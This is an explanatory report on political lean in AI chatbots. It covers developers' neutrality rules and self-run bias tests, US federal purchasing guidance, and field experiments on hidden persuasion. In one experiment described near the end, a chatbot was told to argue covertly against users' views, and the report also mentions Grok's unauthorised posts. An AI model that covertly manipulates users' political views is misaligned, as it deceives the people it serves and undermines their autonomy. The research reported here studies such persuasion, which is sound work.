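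OpenAI's February 2025 rules state that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda", according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. OpenAI therefore counts refusal as a stance, although a policy of refusing or giving both sides seems neutral.

A developer whose chatbot gives both sides must also decide which questions have two sides worth giving, and the chatbot's editorial policy consists largely of those decisions. Most people would accept treating the death penalty as open and vaccine safety as settled. Decisions about tariffs or the medical treatment of transgender teenagers would be much more controversial.

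### What developers publish

OpenAI's main disclosure is the Model Spec, which it describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI embraced "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should help people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

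Under OpenAI's current rulebook, a model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). It also shouldn't adopt a viewpoint just because it guesses that the user prefers it, according to *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026). OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rulebook.

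The rules leave a lot open, including in political disputes, which are usually difficult cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in philosophy to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

When OpenAI had models rank answers by how well they followed its Model Spec, it warned that the results would depend partly on which model did the ranking. Its example was the rule that models should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum", which models could interpret differently.

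OpenAI objected that Convovo's midterm test used the API. The objection is fair about what ChatGPT users see, but OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) explicitly covers the API, so the company's standard of objectivity applies there too.

It is less clear whether GPT-6.1 Sol broke that standard by mostly choosing Democrats. Convovo demanded a choice without saying which side to take, so each answer could count as taking a side on request. The lean appears only across hundreds of answers, so a rule about how to answer one question doesn't easily cover it.

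In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms, and describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise. Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, Claude should try to represent several perspectives. This leaves open who decides whether a consensus exists.

Anthropic puts these aims in the system prompt of its own app and publishes the prompt. It also rewards Claude during training for answers that fit certain written character traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. If that training worked perfectly, Claude would have no left-right lean to detect, although its habit of balancing could still make it recognisable. Companies that use Claude through the API don't have to follow these standards and can configure the model to express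 their own views, so a user of another company's app can't rely on Anthropic's statement.

Grok's developer has published the chatbot's system prompts since Grok's "white genocide" posts in May 2025. This is the most direct disclosure of an instructed lean, but it doesn't cover training and helps only if the published prompt is the one in use. The company called the change behind those posts unauthorised, so its approved prompt didn't describe what Grok was doing that day. Convovo also couldn't read the hidden tokens in its requests to Grok.

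A newspaper that endorses a candidate tells its readers where it stands, and many newspapers keep opinion pieces apart from news. News coverage can still slant without notice, but every reader of an edition can see the same articles, and a critic can go through a year of them. Chatbot conversations, by contrast, are private, and the answers change with the wording, the user and the date.

Readers also expect some newspapers to have a point of view, whereas OpenAI tells users that "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction." If ChatGPT does lean, that assurance makes it harder for users to take the lean into account.

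A developer couldn't disclose a model's lean as simply as a newspaper discloses its own, because a model's lean is a statistical pattern that varies by subject. An informative disclosure would show how often the model favours each side of each issue, with separate results for the app and the API for every version. The results OpenAI and Anthropic have published are overall bias scores, so a user can't use them to find out which way a model leans on immigration or taxes.

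### How the developers test themselves

Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts that ask the model for the same kind of help, but from opposing political perspectives. One prompt might ask for a persuasive essay supporting the Democrats' healthcare policy, and the other for an essay supporting the Republicans'. Anthropic wrote 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. The tasks included essays, stories, jokes, analysis and direct questions about what the model would support.

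Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded each pair of responses, mainly for even-handedness, meaning whether both prompts received help of similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair scores low if one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points. The grader also recorded whether responses acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused.

| Model | Even-handedness |
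|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic regards the top four models as about equal, but their scores don't show how often each one acknowledges opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of responses and Grok 4 in 34%.

A high score shows that a model will help both sides about equally well, which is valuable to users, but the model may still have a lean of its own. It could write equally good essays for and against the death penalty and still recommend abolishing it every time someone asks what it thinks. Anthropic's evaluation includes direct questions about the model's opinion, but they are only one of nine task types. If each type made up a ninth of the pairs, a model that failed every opinion question and passed everything else would still score 89%.

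The score also doesn't show which side a model favors. A model that fails 68 of the 1,350 pairs scores 95% whether all 68 failures shortchange conservatives or half of them shortchange liberals.

A model can score high on even-handedness and still seem politically slanted to readers. Grok scored 96% here, but readers in the later round of Westwood and colleagues' study rated it the most left-leaning.

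Because Anthropic used one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the grader, it checked the grades against those of other models. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance, because most pairs pass. The six models' average score was about 90%, and two graders that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The observed 92% is a little over halfway from 82% to perfect agreement.

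The graders differed most on Llama 4, the lowest-scoring model. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked.

Agreement between graders can't rule out a bias they share. Models from different developers take similar positions on most issues, so two of them could both mistake a mildly left-leaning answer for a neutral one. Human graders from both parties would be a better check, although people are less consistent. In a similar exercise, Anthropic found that human graders agreed only 85% of the time.

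Anthropic also ran Claude with the system prompt that asks for even-handedness, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. The lack of a prompt may explain some of GPT-5's lower score, but Gemini also ran without one and came first. The test was mostly about US politics, and it covered only single replies, so it doesn't show what happens when a user argues back.

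For its 2025 evaluation, OpenAI wrote five questions on each of about 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 then graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing personal opinions, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. Scores ranged from 0 (no bias) to 1.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored at worst 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models' scores were about 30% lower. The reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score 0 either. Here too, the developer used its own model to grade its models, and it compared the GPT-5 models only with their predecessors.

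Strongly worded liberal prompts made the models less objective than strongly worded conservative ones did. This could be because the models go along with liberal framing more readily, but the liberal prompts may also have been more provocative. OpenAI left web search out of the evaluation, so it doesn't measure behaviour like Grok's in the midterm test, where most answers depended on search.

OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of bias. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite an Anthropic analysis in which about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If a similar share of ChatGPT's responses were political, the share of those showing signs of bias would still be below 0.2%. Yet in the rerun of the Post's experiment, 72.6%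 of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left. The rerun used a newer model and questions that invite a verdict. Its judges also counted mild preferences, and estimates of how common bias is are hard to interpret without knowing the threshold for counting it.

These tests also serve the companies' interests. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its neutrality as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". This gives developers a reason to prefer a measure on which they do well. That motive doesn't make the results wrong, and Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions so that others can repeat the test.

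### Neutrality rules for government purchases

The US government has made neutrality a condition of selling language models to federal agencies. President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on 23 July 2025, which requires models to be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty, and be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

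That last rule resembles the claim that a stable lean is an undisclosed editorial stance, because it combines intention with concealment. An accidental lean from training data doesn't seem to break the rule, and neither does an instructed lean that users can easily look up. A lean that a developer has measured and left in place is harder to classify, since keeping a lean isn't obviously the same as intentionally encoding it. But an official could still object to any of these under the broader requirement of neutrality.

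The White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order in Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Before buying a model, an agency must ask the vendor for:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of such things as training, known risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

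If the planned use calls for it, an agency may also request system prompts, details of content filters, the methods and results of bias tests, and any changes made to comply with another government's rules. Vought gives paired political prompts as an example of a bias test. Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract.

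Large developers mostly publish the required documents already, and a vendor can supply all of them without reporting a political lean. The guidance sets no maximum lean and names no standard test. Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies should amend only "to the extent practicable". Vendors make their disclosures to the agency, so the public may never see them.

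Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) observes that the guidance reads more like rules for high-risk contracts than like the order's political language. David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser, had said the order mainly targeted diversity, equity and inclusion.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and Digital Policy Alert lists that deadline as passed. The guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it there too. It doesn't require the same contract terms for models under a free open-source licence, and it doesn't regulate the chatbots that the public uses.

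Rules elsewhere have different aims. China's "core socialist values" rule prescribes a stance instead of forbidding one. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary could help outsiders trace an accidental lean, but it isn't a test of political neutrality.

### Whether a neutral position exists

Any rule against bias needs a neutral position to measure from, and some scholars argue that there isn't one. A standard based on the midpoint between the two US parties would shift whenever either party did, and it wouldn't match the midpoint between Sweden's parties. One based on average public opinion could include the majority's factual errors. Giving every view equal space would promote fringe views, and following experts doesn't help with questions of value. A developer has to choose one of these standards,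 and people who prefer another will see the result as biased.

Leans still differ, and researchers can measure the differences without an agreed neutral point. They can show, for example, that Grok supports deporting dual citizens more than five other models do, or that a model helps more with one side's requests than the other's. If every chatbot must have some stance, a developer can't be blamed just because its chatbot has one, and the case for telling users about it becomes stronger.

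Developers who aim for even-handedness can reasonably reply that measuring how a model treats people doesn't require deciding where the political centre is. A conservative and a liberal who ask for help with a speech should both get good speeches, whatever the correct view of taxes is. Anthropic argues that a model fails to respect users' independence if it makes one side's case more persuasively or won't engage with some arguments. It also concedes that people don't agree on how to define or measure political bias.

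Even-handedness works best when users say which side they want to hear. Someone who asks whether the minimum wage should rise, or which issues matter most in an election, hasn't chosen a side. Even a model that is equally helpful to everyone must then choose what to mention first and how much space to give each point.

### How much a hidden lean can move users

The best evidence on whether covert persuasion works in ordinary use comes from a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla. They built a chatbot platform that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and had features like those of commercial apps. Registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota spent four weeks getting used to it, and the researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

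For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of those groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no vote, compared with 21 points for the one open conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on votes could be zero, though a more sensitive index built from three questions did show a small effect. In a separate test within the experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave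 a balanced view.

| Form of persuasion | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Covert argument, average over everyone assigned to it | 0.034 |
| Covert argument, estimate for those who received it because of their assignment | 0.068 |
| Paid conversation about social media with a favourable slant | 0.168 |
| One open conversation about basic income | 0.36 |

The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added prompts about the economy to the home page. But people whose earlier conversations offered more chances heard the argument more than twice as often and were no more persuaded. A passing mention in a conversation about something else probably doesn't persuade people much.

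The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues conclude that manipulation would hurt companies commercially, and that outside audits could detect it because it has to appear in the answers. The commercial harm may be smaller for a chatbot that has always had the same lean, since its users would have no earlier, neutral version to compare it with.

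The experiment is a strong test of a company secretly promoting one policy, but a less direct test of a stable lean. A chatbot with a lean doesn't have to bring up politics, and its best chance to persuade comes when users ask a political question themselves and read a whole answer. The social media test is closer to that situation. Its effect was about five times that of the covert argument, and an effect of about 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later. But social media may be easier to change minds about than a party or a candidate, and participants had been paid to discuss it.

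Such conversations are a small part of chatbot use. In the last week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. People who raise politics are also likely to be politically engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change. But Velez and colleagues deliberately kept their chatbot restrained and changed only its instructions, so a company that trained a model to persuade might have a larger effect.

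In survey experiments with 19,145 people, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven models were more persuasive in political conversations than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive, so two families with the same lean could differ in how much they sway people. In UK experiments with almost 77,000 people, chatbots were most persuasive when they used many facts and much evidence, but those arguments tended to be less accurate, according to LSE.

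Even a small effect could decide a close election if it always pushed in the same direction. A 1-point shift among all voters would turn a 50–50 tie into 51–49. If only a quarter of voters used the chatbot, the result would be 50.25 to 49.75. In the experiment, the chatbot argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters, so its effects on the group partly cancelled out. A model family with a steady lean would push all its users the same way, though a rival with the opposite lean could offset this for people who used both.
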